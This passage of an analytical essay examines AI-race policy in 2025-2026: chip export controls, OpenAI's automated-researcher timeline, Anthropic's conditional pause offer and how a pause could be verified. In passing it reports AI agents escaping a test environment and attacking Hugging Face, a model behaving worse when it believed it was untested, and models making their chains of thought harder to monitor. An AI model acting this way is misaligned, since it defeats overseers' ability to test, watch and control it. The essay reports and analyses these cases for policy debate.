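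Chinese chips have improved. In January 2025 Amodei noted that there was no significant cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest Ascend chips were handling a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This falls far short of training frontier models on them, but each Huawei chip used to run models for customers can free an Nvidia chip for training. We can't know how much of this would have happened without the controls.

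If Huang is right, the controls lengthen the United States' lead now but shorten it later. That is worthwhile if powerful AI arrives within a few years, but not if it takes twenty. Amodei said in March 2025 that he was 70% to 80% confident it would arrive in about two to four years. He would keep the controls even if it took much longer, but he does not think they can hold China back for more than a few years.

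### Can a lead pay for caution?

Amodei wants the democracies to use their extra time for safety and still beat the autocracies "comfortably". If they considered a one-year margin comfortable, a two-year lead would give them a year for safety, but a seven-month lead would give them no time unless they were comfortable with a smaller margin.

If the United States is two years ahead of China but a company is only two months ahead of its nearest American rival, the company cannot use those two years to slow down unless its rival slows down too. At Davos, Amodei treated agreement between rival companies as the easy part. Without chip sales to China, he said, the race would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

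That leaves out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, as well as what Amodei and Hassabis would work out. Amodei did not offer to delay anything if the chip sales stopped, or say how much slower he would go. The two men could have agreed on terms in advance, to take effect only if Washington banned the sales. They would have given up nothing until then.

He was more realistic in his essay a week later, where he relied on laws that would bind every company. But the laws he could point to, in California and New York, required developers to disclose their safety practices and did not limit how fast they could develop AI. He also complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even the simplest measures because there was so much money to be made.

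Waiting would be expensive for Anthropic. Amodei said at Davos that its revenue had grown tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025. At that rate, a company that fell six months behind would have about a third of the revenue it would otherwise have had.

Anthropic did once give up a lead. According to Amodei, it held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He thinks the delay hurt Anthropic commercially. It achieved very little because no other company waited, and the race started anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

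States have a less encouraging record. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 but kept building bombs while the negotiations failed.

Amodei's account of how AI companies behave gives another reason for doubt. He wrote in 2025 that when companies discover how to train a model for a quarter of the cost, they spend all the savings on training a smarter one, because it is worth so much. A company that gains extra months could easily use them to get further ahead. To prevent that, someone would have to decide before the lead appeared how much of it to use for safety, and who would check.

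### Does talk of a race feed the race?

Tegmark also argues that the plan defeats itself, because if the West tries to win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He proposes that each country set safety standards for AI in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could develop AI they know how to control as fast as they liked, but could not develop AGI until they had shown with quantitative evidence that it was safe. Countries would not need to trust each other at the start. But a government that thought it could control AGI, or that feared its rival more than it feared AGI, would still be tempted to set low standards.

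Others made similar complaints about tone. In *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance*, Scott (2025) was writing about the American government's plan, not Amodei's, but warned that describing AI as a race with winners and losers could increase fear and division. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supported export controls but disliked the adversarial framing and thought Amodei had committed himself to racing.

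The stag hunt shows how such language could do harm. If a rival has announced that it will use its lead to gain military superiority, the payoff for being left behind is lower than the 0 assumed earlier. If it is −7, a country needs to be more than 93% sure that its rival will slow down before slowing down itself, up from 87.5%. Amodei wrote in 2025 of a possible "commanding and long-lasting lead" for America and its allies, which gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to hurry.

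Amodei's replies are mostly about his intentions. He writes that he isn't hostile to China, that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-powered repression, that everybody should share the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and that he only wants to keep authoritarian governments from military dominance. The official would still have reason to hurry, because China would have to trust the winner to share those benefits.

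A better answer for Amodei is that China would race anyway. In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That was five years before the United States imposed its main controls on AI chips and seven years before Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His essays have probably done little to change China's plans. American policy matters more, and Amodei was trying to influence it.

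Amodei was open to changing course if there were strong evidence that the danger was close. In March 2025 he thought such evidence might make more cooperation with China possible, and in January 2026 he wrote that it would justify much stronger rules. But he also explained why the evidence might come too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and when researchers altered a model internally so that it believed nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it could be dangerous without ever producing such evidence.

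## 2025 to 2026: automated AI research becomes a company goal

While Amodei was arguing that the leader in AI could use it to build still better AI, OpenAI said on 28 October 2025 that it wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Nine days later, OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement.

### From a "larval version" to a deadline

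In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He thought speeding up AI research was perhaps the most significant use of advanced AI, because doing a decade's research in a year or a month would transform the rate of progress. Researchers were already using AI tools to help them build better AI. Altman said this was different from an AI updating its own code without help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

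In February 2023, OpenAI had thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. Altman now wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem before companies made superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he did not suggest slowing down to give them time. He expected people to cope because the change would be gradual.

Altman and Pachocki gave the dates in a livestream. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the intern was supposed to speed up human researchers significantly, and the 2028 system to run research projects on its own. Altman posted that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI. He added that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", but that the public ought to know about it. Companies like OpenAI had long regarded an AI that could do research to improve itself as a "holy grail",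 as The Information noted, but they had not usually given a month for it.

Altman preferred this goal to AGI because people disagree about what AGI means. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as wanting to build an automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". That is sensible, but it weakens any promise to slow down near AGI, because an AI that is good at AI research could start full recursive self-improvement whether or not anybody calls it AGI. An automated researcher is a clearer warning sign than "close to AGI", and OpenAI had a schedule for building one.

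### Can a company aim for 2028 and ask whether to slow down?

In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. It said that safety research could help with global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development to more carefully study these systems" as they came closer to recursive self-improvement.

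OpenAI did not say that the field should slow down, or what research result would show whether it should. It was firmer about deployment, writing that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". But if "deploy" means only release to customers, the statement does not cover systems used inside the company's own laboratory, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

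The October targets and the November post are compatible, because a company can plan to reach a point by a certain date and still think that everyone should reconsider before getting there. But OpenAI did not say which would take priority if they conflicted. It could have said in advance that it would accept a one-year delay if the field slowed down, which would have moved the automated researcher to about March 2029. It could also have promised that once the intern, its first target, was ready, it would start no larger training run until it had published its answer to the post's question about slowing down. That question did not concern a remote possibility, since OpenAI estimated in the same post that AI systems were "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%".

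OpenAI also had stronger reasons to meet its targets than to act on its question about slowing down. A chief executive who announces a date in public will be embarrassed to miss it, though Altman lessened this by warning that OpenAI might fail. In the livestream he also spoke of commitments for about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, and of eventually building a gigawatt a week. Spending on that scale makes slowing down more expensive. Asking whether the whole field should slow down put none of OpenAI's money or reputation at stake, and gave it no reason to slow down alone.

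The dates were still useful to anyone who wanted a slowdown, because a government that knows when a company expects to automate its research also knows how long it has to make rules. This use fits Altman's stated reason for publishing the dates, which was the public interest.

OpenAI's wording then became more cautious. In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) put an automated researcher first among the company's three goals. Altman had earlier promised a "true automated AI researcher" for March 2028, but they now wrote that by then AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They said that automating everything would be dangerous, and wanted an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown at the frontier "when needed". The Decoder considered this demand somewhat at odds with the company's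 goals.

The new wording makes the target easier to reconcile with a slowdown, since a system that works alongside people is one stage short of full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI could in principle build such a system and stop there, but there may be no technical barrier between the two stages. Once an AI can run a research project from start to finish, people remain part of the process only because the company keeps them there. Waiting for their approval takes time, so a company in a race would be tempted to remove them.

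### Was the intern ready by September 2026?

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of developing an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also said it was making "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028.

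The most widely quoted figure was that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each workday of human labor in mid-August. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on a computer by itself.) OpenAI was measuring how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a failed experiment counted as much as eight hours spent on a successful one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) instead took the figure to mean that agents produced more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. Since 3.1 eight-hour days come to about 25 hours, the figure equals roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock on every working day. That was still a big change, because before June the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's.

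OpenAI's spending figures are also hard to interpret. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. The median had been around $150 in early July, judging by Willison's description of the chart. He guessed that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the jump could reflect a higher price for the new model rather than greater use.

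The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a great deal over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

Task success rates come closest to measuring whether OpenAI's agents meet the definition of an intern. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. By its judgments, success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Only a tiny share of the agents' output was high-level planning.

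By the September definition, OpenAI probably met its target. Human interns need help too, so needing occasional intervention does not disqualify the system. The evidence is weakest for tasks that take a few days, because the intervention figure covers tasks of a day at most, and agents needed more help as tasks became more complex.

It is less clear whether OpenAI met its target under the October 2025 description, which said the intern would significantly speed up human researchers. OpenAI reported that many of its staff felt that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warned that progress would probably not keep pace with the measurements because of bottlenecks like those Amdahl's law describes. A better test would compare how long similar teams take to reach the same result with and without agents. OpenAI also set the target, defined it and judged the outcome itself.

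### Pachocki's reasons for going on

On the same day, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist published the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that AI could keep improving at its current speed until it reached recursive self-improvement. He worried that nobody was prepared for what would follow.

His tone had changed since April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and he told reporters that recent progress had been surprisingly slow and that they should expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Between the two statements, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

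Pachocki said OpenAI was aiming for recursive self-improvement anyway because the company believed it was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he did not think greatly accelerating AI research was the right thing for researchers to do collectively, especially in the short term. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI cannot change the outcome by holding back alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But the heads of research at Anthropic and Google could give the same reason, and then nobody would hold back.

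He proposed that researchers direct the increasingly automated work towards alignment and monitoring and find ways to keep people involved. At the same time, companies would coordinate to slow down as needed until they had confidence in those measures. He also wanted governments or outside auditors to turn the companies' safety frameworks into mandatory standards for continued development.

Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", a stronger commitment than any in the November 2025 post. OpenAI similarly promised to slow or stop if it found that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and it had just paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI itself decides, however, what is needed or unacceptable. Pachocki's best-known sentence, that no laboratory can responsibly continue at maximum speed "for much longer", leaves similar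 freedom. It implies that laboratories could still do so in September 2026, and he did not say for how long.

The Next Web reports that Altman reposted the essay and called it important, and that Pachocki had signed an open letter in July asking the American government to pace AI development. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it should not necessarily try to get there rapidly. It kept the March 2028 date, but said that the law should require companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and that it would keep reporting its own progress without such a law.

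### Meta and Anthropic

On 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He presented this as a sign that superintelligence was in sight, whereas Suleyman wanted to forbid such self-improvement, at least when nobody supervised it. Zuckerberg promised to be rigorous about safety and careful about which models Meta made open source, but he did not mention slowing down.

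People at Anthropic sounded more worried. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that between 2027 and 2030 humanity would have to decide whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves. In practice, a few companies, including Anthropic, would face that decision first.

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, based his forecast of full recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, which he thought more than 60% likely, mostly on public evidence. He cited METR's estimates of how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, before AI fails at it half the time. The answer was about 30 seconds in 2022 and about 12 hours in early 2026. He also described tests of specific research skills:

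| Skill | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the results of published papers | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Building systems for machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

In the third test, a person would need four to eight hours to make the training four times faster. AI was weaker at the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Small open models scored 25% to 28% when agents did this training, while the versions made by professional researchers scored 51%.

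Clark argued that AI could automate most of its own development without being brilliant, because researchers usually advance the field by making a system larger and fixing what breaks, and only occasionally need a radical new idea. He thought in May 2026 that AI could not yet produce such ideas, so he gave only a 30% chance for 2027. If it had not happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods had a fundamental deficiency.

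The forecast could also fail if the companies decided to stop. Clark did not mention that possibility there, although a month later Anthropic offered to slow down if others did. The decision would not be up to the largest companies alone, because investors were also funding startups to automate AI research. Clark mentioned one, Recursive Superintelligence, which had just raised $500 million.

Axios' *Intelligence explosion* reported that the Anthropic Institute, which Clark heads, wanted to work out how to run a "fire drill" for a sudden acceleration, to test how company leaders, boards and governments would react. The institute also promised to publish more about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work.

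In November 2026, Anthropic described the same trend to investors as an advantage. In the video that Willison transcribed, Tom Brown says that Anthropic could discover compute multipliers faster as it approaches recursive self-improvement, because Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself". As an early example, he says that moving Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, and that Mythos did it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help.

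If Claude found a twofold improvement every six months, the same chips would do four times as much after a year, or 16 times as much if it found one every three months. A company that wanted to limit the pace would have to hold back some of these gains or make Claude wait while people checked them.

Anthropic could still let Claude find multipliers under the speed limits that Amodei called for later that month, as long as people decided which ones to use and when. But investors were hearing that the gains would come "faster and faster", which would not fit a company about to slow down. A company can be sued for misleading investors, so what it tells them deserves at least as much weight as an essay.

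### Would safety research keep up?

The companies' main defence is that automated research would also speed up work on safety. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that alignment is a hard research problem, and that people would need AI to test ideas and find mistakes in order to solve it. OpenAI said in September that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher.

Alignment research so far offers some support for this. Pachocki pointed out that its successes have been closely tied to general progress in AI. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Another is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, which became possible only once companies had built reasoning models. There is also early evidence that AI can do alignment research itself.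 Clark described an Anthropic experiment in which a researcher gave a team of agents a direction and they found better ways to supervise AI than a method people had designed. But the experiment was small, and the agents' methods did not yet carry over to a model of the kind Anthropic sells.

Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was that other people's AI will be able to break into most computer systems, so defenders need powerful AI of their own to secure those systems first. Kahn called this circular, since the answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI. The argument is not quite circular for one company if others will build dangerous AI whatever it does. It is a much worse argument for the whole industry, because if every laboratory speeds up to defend against the rest, each adds to the danger it is defending against, which already includes an attack on Hugging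 Face by OpenAI's own agents.

The main objection to automated safety research is that AI may speed up capability work sooner, or by more, than safety work. Pachocki himself wrote that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. Researchers can check in minutes whether a training program runs faster, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a model would keep its values when it thought nobody was watching.

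Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new model and 12 months to make sure it is safe, and does both at once. If AI then makes building four times faster and safety work twice as fast, the next model takes three months to build and six to make safe. If the company waits for the safety work, it finishes a model every six months, twice its old pace. If it doesn't wait, safety work falls behind even though it has sped up, and after a year the company has built four models but made sure that only two are safe. So the defence holds only for a company that waits for safety work to finish. Pachocki accepted this when he wrote that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI systems.

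That confidence is becoming harder to get. Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought, because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it down. A model may therefore be safer than the last one while its developers are less able to confirm it, which is a serious problem if they want to delegate their safety research to it.

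Errors could also build up. Clark gave the example of an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate. If each model trains the next and nobody corrects the errors, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. If people corrected half of the errors in each generation, accuracy after 500 would be about 78%, but they could do that only if they were still involved and could find the errors.

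A company that relies on this defence could show how much of its automated research is about safety. OpenAI sorted its agents' work by stage, such as writing code or analyzing results, and outsiders cannot tell from this how much of it went to alignment. OpenAI found that when it restricted work on Astra in August, researchers moved to other models, which used most of the freed computing power. It concluded that discussions about pace should also cover how to use computing power that new controls leave idle. If companies agreed to use it for safety research, a slowdown in capability work could speed up that research as well as give it more time.

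## June 2026: Anthropic offers to slow down if others do

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Four days later, Altman and Pachocki put an automated researcher first among OpenAI's goals. Anthropic's offer comes near the end of *When AI builds itself*, an essay Favaro and Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute, the company's group for studying AI's effects on the world. Most of the essay is about how much Claude was already speeding up Anthropic's work.

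### Three futures

Favaro and Clark imagined three ways that AI development could go.

In one scenario, progress stalls, perhaps because adding more chips and data doesn't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Today's models would still change the economy as they spread, but governments would have the most time to adapt. Favaro and Clark thought this unlikely because nothing they could measure had begun to level off.

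In another scenario, AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They thought the evidence pointed to this scenario.

The last scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which people only oversee a "virtual lab" that AI runs. They were least certain about what would happen to alignment in this scenario. The models might solve the problem, be wise enough to stop if they couldn't, or pass on faults that grew with each generation. Daily life might change more slowly than laboratory research, since even a more intelligent machine would have to wait decades to learn a drug's long-term effects.

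A slowdown would be easiest in the second future, while people still decide what to train next, so it matters how far Anthropic had already moved into that future.

### The figures from inside Anthropic

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, however important or trivial |
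| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Measures quantity, not quality |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview | 4 times as much as without AI (median of 130) | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months | Another Claude judged the results |
| How often the model proposed a better next step than the researcher | 64%, up from 51% five months earlier | Covers only moments when the researcher had gone off course |

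Favaro and Clark disclosed most of these weaknesses themselves. They called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. They also chose the more cautious of two figures for Claude's share of the code. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put that share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experiments.

Even a perfect measure of coding would be a poor measure of the speed of research. If coding takes half of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes coding eight times faster while nothing else changes, the company finishes the model less than 1.8 times as fast. Favaro and Clark reported a bottleneck at Anthropic, where people could no longer review code as quickly as Claude produced it. Computing power is another bottleneck. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) doubted that AI could easily expand its own capabilities while training capacity was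 so scarce.

Some of the extra output was also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have spent that long on them, so they did not speed up its next model by that much.

The next-step test comes closest to measuring research judgement. It used 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would have chosen better than the researcher about 40% of the time. That is impressive, but it doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the staff.

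Claude did much better when people set the goal. In the alignment experiment Clark described in May, two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

The best evidence about overall speed came from METR, which is outside the company. By its measure, the length of task AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which is 1.75 times as fast. Companies also had far more chips by then, so AI's help can explain only part of the change.

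The 52-fold figure is how much Claude sped up a program that trains a small model, and Favaro and Clark warned readers not to take it as a real-world training speedup. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, incorrectly wrote that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months before.

The figures show that Anthropic's staff had handed over most of the coding and much of the experimental work, but not that models were improving four or eight times as fast.

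### What Anthropic offered

Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research and society could catch up. They wrote that if companies had a way to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

This is close to the promise Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike to get from Hassabis nine months earlier, but it is weaker in two ways. "We expect" is a forecast of what Anthropic would do, not a promise, and Anthropic would not have to act until a verification system existed, which might never happen.

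In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a stricter commitment that had been central to its Responsible Scaling Policy: never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Favaro and Clark gave much the same reason in June. They wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would only change who was ahead.

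The offer has no defined trigger. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but they left all three open. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* took recursive self-improvement to be the trigger. That is certainly what worried Favaro and Clark, but they did not say how much of it would be enough to start a pause. They could have suggested a measure from their own data, such as the share of open-ended tasks that agents complete without correction.

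They also did not name the companies that would have to join, saying only that there must be several, in more than one country. Anthropic could therefore decide later who counts as "near the frontier". If the phrase covers a company three months behind the leaders, it includes at least one in China. The more companies it covers, the more likely it is that one will refuse and so release Anthropic from its offer. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and that Elon Musk would never agree to one, let alone China (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

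Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the offer. Carrying it out would require a large sacrifice, but a smaller one than stopping alone, because rivals could not overtake Anthropic if they stopped too. Anthropic had just passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI company, so it stood to gain more than most from a pause that kept the companies in the same positions.

In the stag hunt's terms, Anthropic was saying that it would rather slow down together (9) than race while the others slowed (8). Aumann's objection was that a company planning to race would say this too. But the demand for verification makes Anthropic's offer easier to believe, because the same inspectors would check Anthropic and its rivals, though it also makes the offer harder to act on.

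Anthropic promised unconditionally to help build the systems a slowdown would need, organize talks on the subject, and publish the results. Until inspectors exist, outsiders can check only whether it has kept those promises.

### What inspectors would have to detect

Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify an agreement about a complex technology. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors watched them destroy almost 2,700 missiles and kept watch outside a missile factory in each country. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

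Favaro and Clark wrote that an AI agreement would be harder to enforce than earlier arms treaties because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their ingredients have many other uses, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries also took decades to build the inspections and trust behind those treaties, and Favaro and Clark wrote, "We don't have that long."

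The treaty also differed in banning a whole class of missile, so finding a single one proved cheating. Finding a data center full of chips wouldn't prove cheating during an AI slowdown, because companies would still be serving customers. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what companies were using them for. They would have to notice if a company trained a model on chips it said were answering questions, or split a training run among several sites. AI agents doing research would be the hardest to catch, because from outside they look like customers' agents.

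A company could cheat on a pause by hiding a small share of its computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, 6% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is about as much as OpenAI used in total two years earlier. That might be too little to train a new frontier model, but it would be plenty for finding better algorithms to use once the pause ended.

Christian Catalini, co-founder of the payments company Lightspark, argued in Forbes that international agreements are hopeless because companies can hide chips and nobody can verify that they comply. "Delegating to diplomacy is just cope," he wrote, as MINT Research (2026) reported.

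Technology may make verification easier. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered funding for changes to chips, or to the software that runs on them, that would let a chip attest to its location or help inspectors verify its use without exposing private data. But Longview was still seeking research proposals, so it did not have a working system. Goldstein thinks enforcement would be infeasible without monitoring the whole supply chain, which at least involves few companies, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates chip manufacturing.

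Catalini's objection is stronger against a limit on research than against a ban on very large training runs, which are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power. A pause in those runs would therefore be easier to verify than the slower pace that most AI leaders say they prefer.

### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's blueprint

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough, because Mythos Preview had proved that AI models could affect national security. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government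 could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

He wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, and that they might then need stricter rules. But he did not want those rules before the evidence supported them, and he did not propose a slowdown.

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the day before Anthropic's offer. The company argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and keep policymakers informed.

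| | Favaro and Clark | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would decide on a slowdown | Frontier companies in several countries, by agreement | Nobody yet | Democratic governments |
| What outsiders would examine | Whether companies had really slowed | Models above a compute threshold | The most capable models before release, and progress towards recursive self-improvement |
| Who could stop a release | Not discussed | The government | Only the developer |
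| China | Not mentioned | Denied advanced chips | Subject to tighter export controls |

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* correctly presented OpenAI's plan as different from Anthropic's. But OpenAI's sentence about "any one lab" doesn't address Anthropic's offer, which required several labs to act together. OpenAI's better point is that a group of companies has no more right than a single company to decide for everybody else. Still, each company sets its own pace until governments decide, and OpenAI did not offer to slow down in the meantime.

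Amodei's plan would let the government block a model's release, but a company might still use the blocked model in its own research. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also wanted regular outside assessments of powerful models that companies use internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

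Amodei's essay is harder to reconcile with his own company's offer. Favaro and Clark's proposal depended on frontier developers in several countries trusting a common inspection system. Amodei still wanted the coalition of democracies he had proposed in 2024, which would deny chips to its adversaries and be in "the strongest position to contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

It's possible to want both, as the United States did when it negotiated missile limits with a country it was trying to contain. But a Chinese official who read the two texts together would have good reason to ask whether the pause was meant to make everyone safer or to preserve an American lead. Favaro and Clark could have answered that question by discussing China, but they didn't, and Goldstein considers this the essay's most serious omission.

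### The dispute over motives

Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before it made the offer, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. It had also drawn a lot of attention in April by withholding Mythos Preview from the public as too dangerous. Nolan reported that some observers saw the essay as a way to build excitement before the share sale.

Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* made the point as a joke. It begins by admiring the company's altruism, concludes that "these guys are good at marketing", and ends by asking what the shares will cost. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Giansiracusa did not think the call to slow down was genuine, because he had read Amodei's essays and believed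 Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

Others suspected Anthropic of trying to shape regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused it of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it wanted rules that would hold back competitors. Anthropic rejects this. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) questioned whether the company sincerely wanted outside input. It also warned that governments use claims about national security to expand their power, as the American government did when it treated encryption as a weapon.

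Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about the criticism, but some of the record supports the company. On 7 May, before the filing, Anthropic (2026) listed AI-driven research among the institute's four subjects, and the company told Axios that it would publish detailed information about how AI was speeding up its work. It did so in the June essay. This is only modest support, because a company starts preparing for a listing long before it files.

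In his June essay, Amodei rejected the idea that AI has a marketing problem. He wrote that people are worried because the risks are real, and that he saw it as his duty to be open about them. In September he added that Anthropic had kept warning people and asking for regulation even when critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

Anthropic has also acted against its own interests. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview. It let METR see unpublished material and review its claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk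 Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim. Anthropic also set up a $200 million fund for outside research on the economic effects of AI, though this is only about 0.02% of its valuation.

The quarrel with the Pentagon is the best evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, but that principle was about how customers use its models, not how fast it builds them. None of these decisions slowed its research, and its staff kept using Mythos Preview. The six-week model delay that Anthropic announced in November is more relevant, though it came five months after the June offer.

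Anthropic's proposal only partly fits the charge of regulatory capture. Small developers would fall below Amodei's compute threshold, so the rules would burden companies approaching the frontier, for whom testing costs more in proportion to revenue, and this would help Anthropic. But the government could also block Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic could not count on lenient treatment. Within days of the offer, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns.

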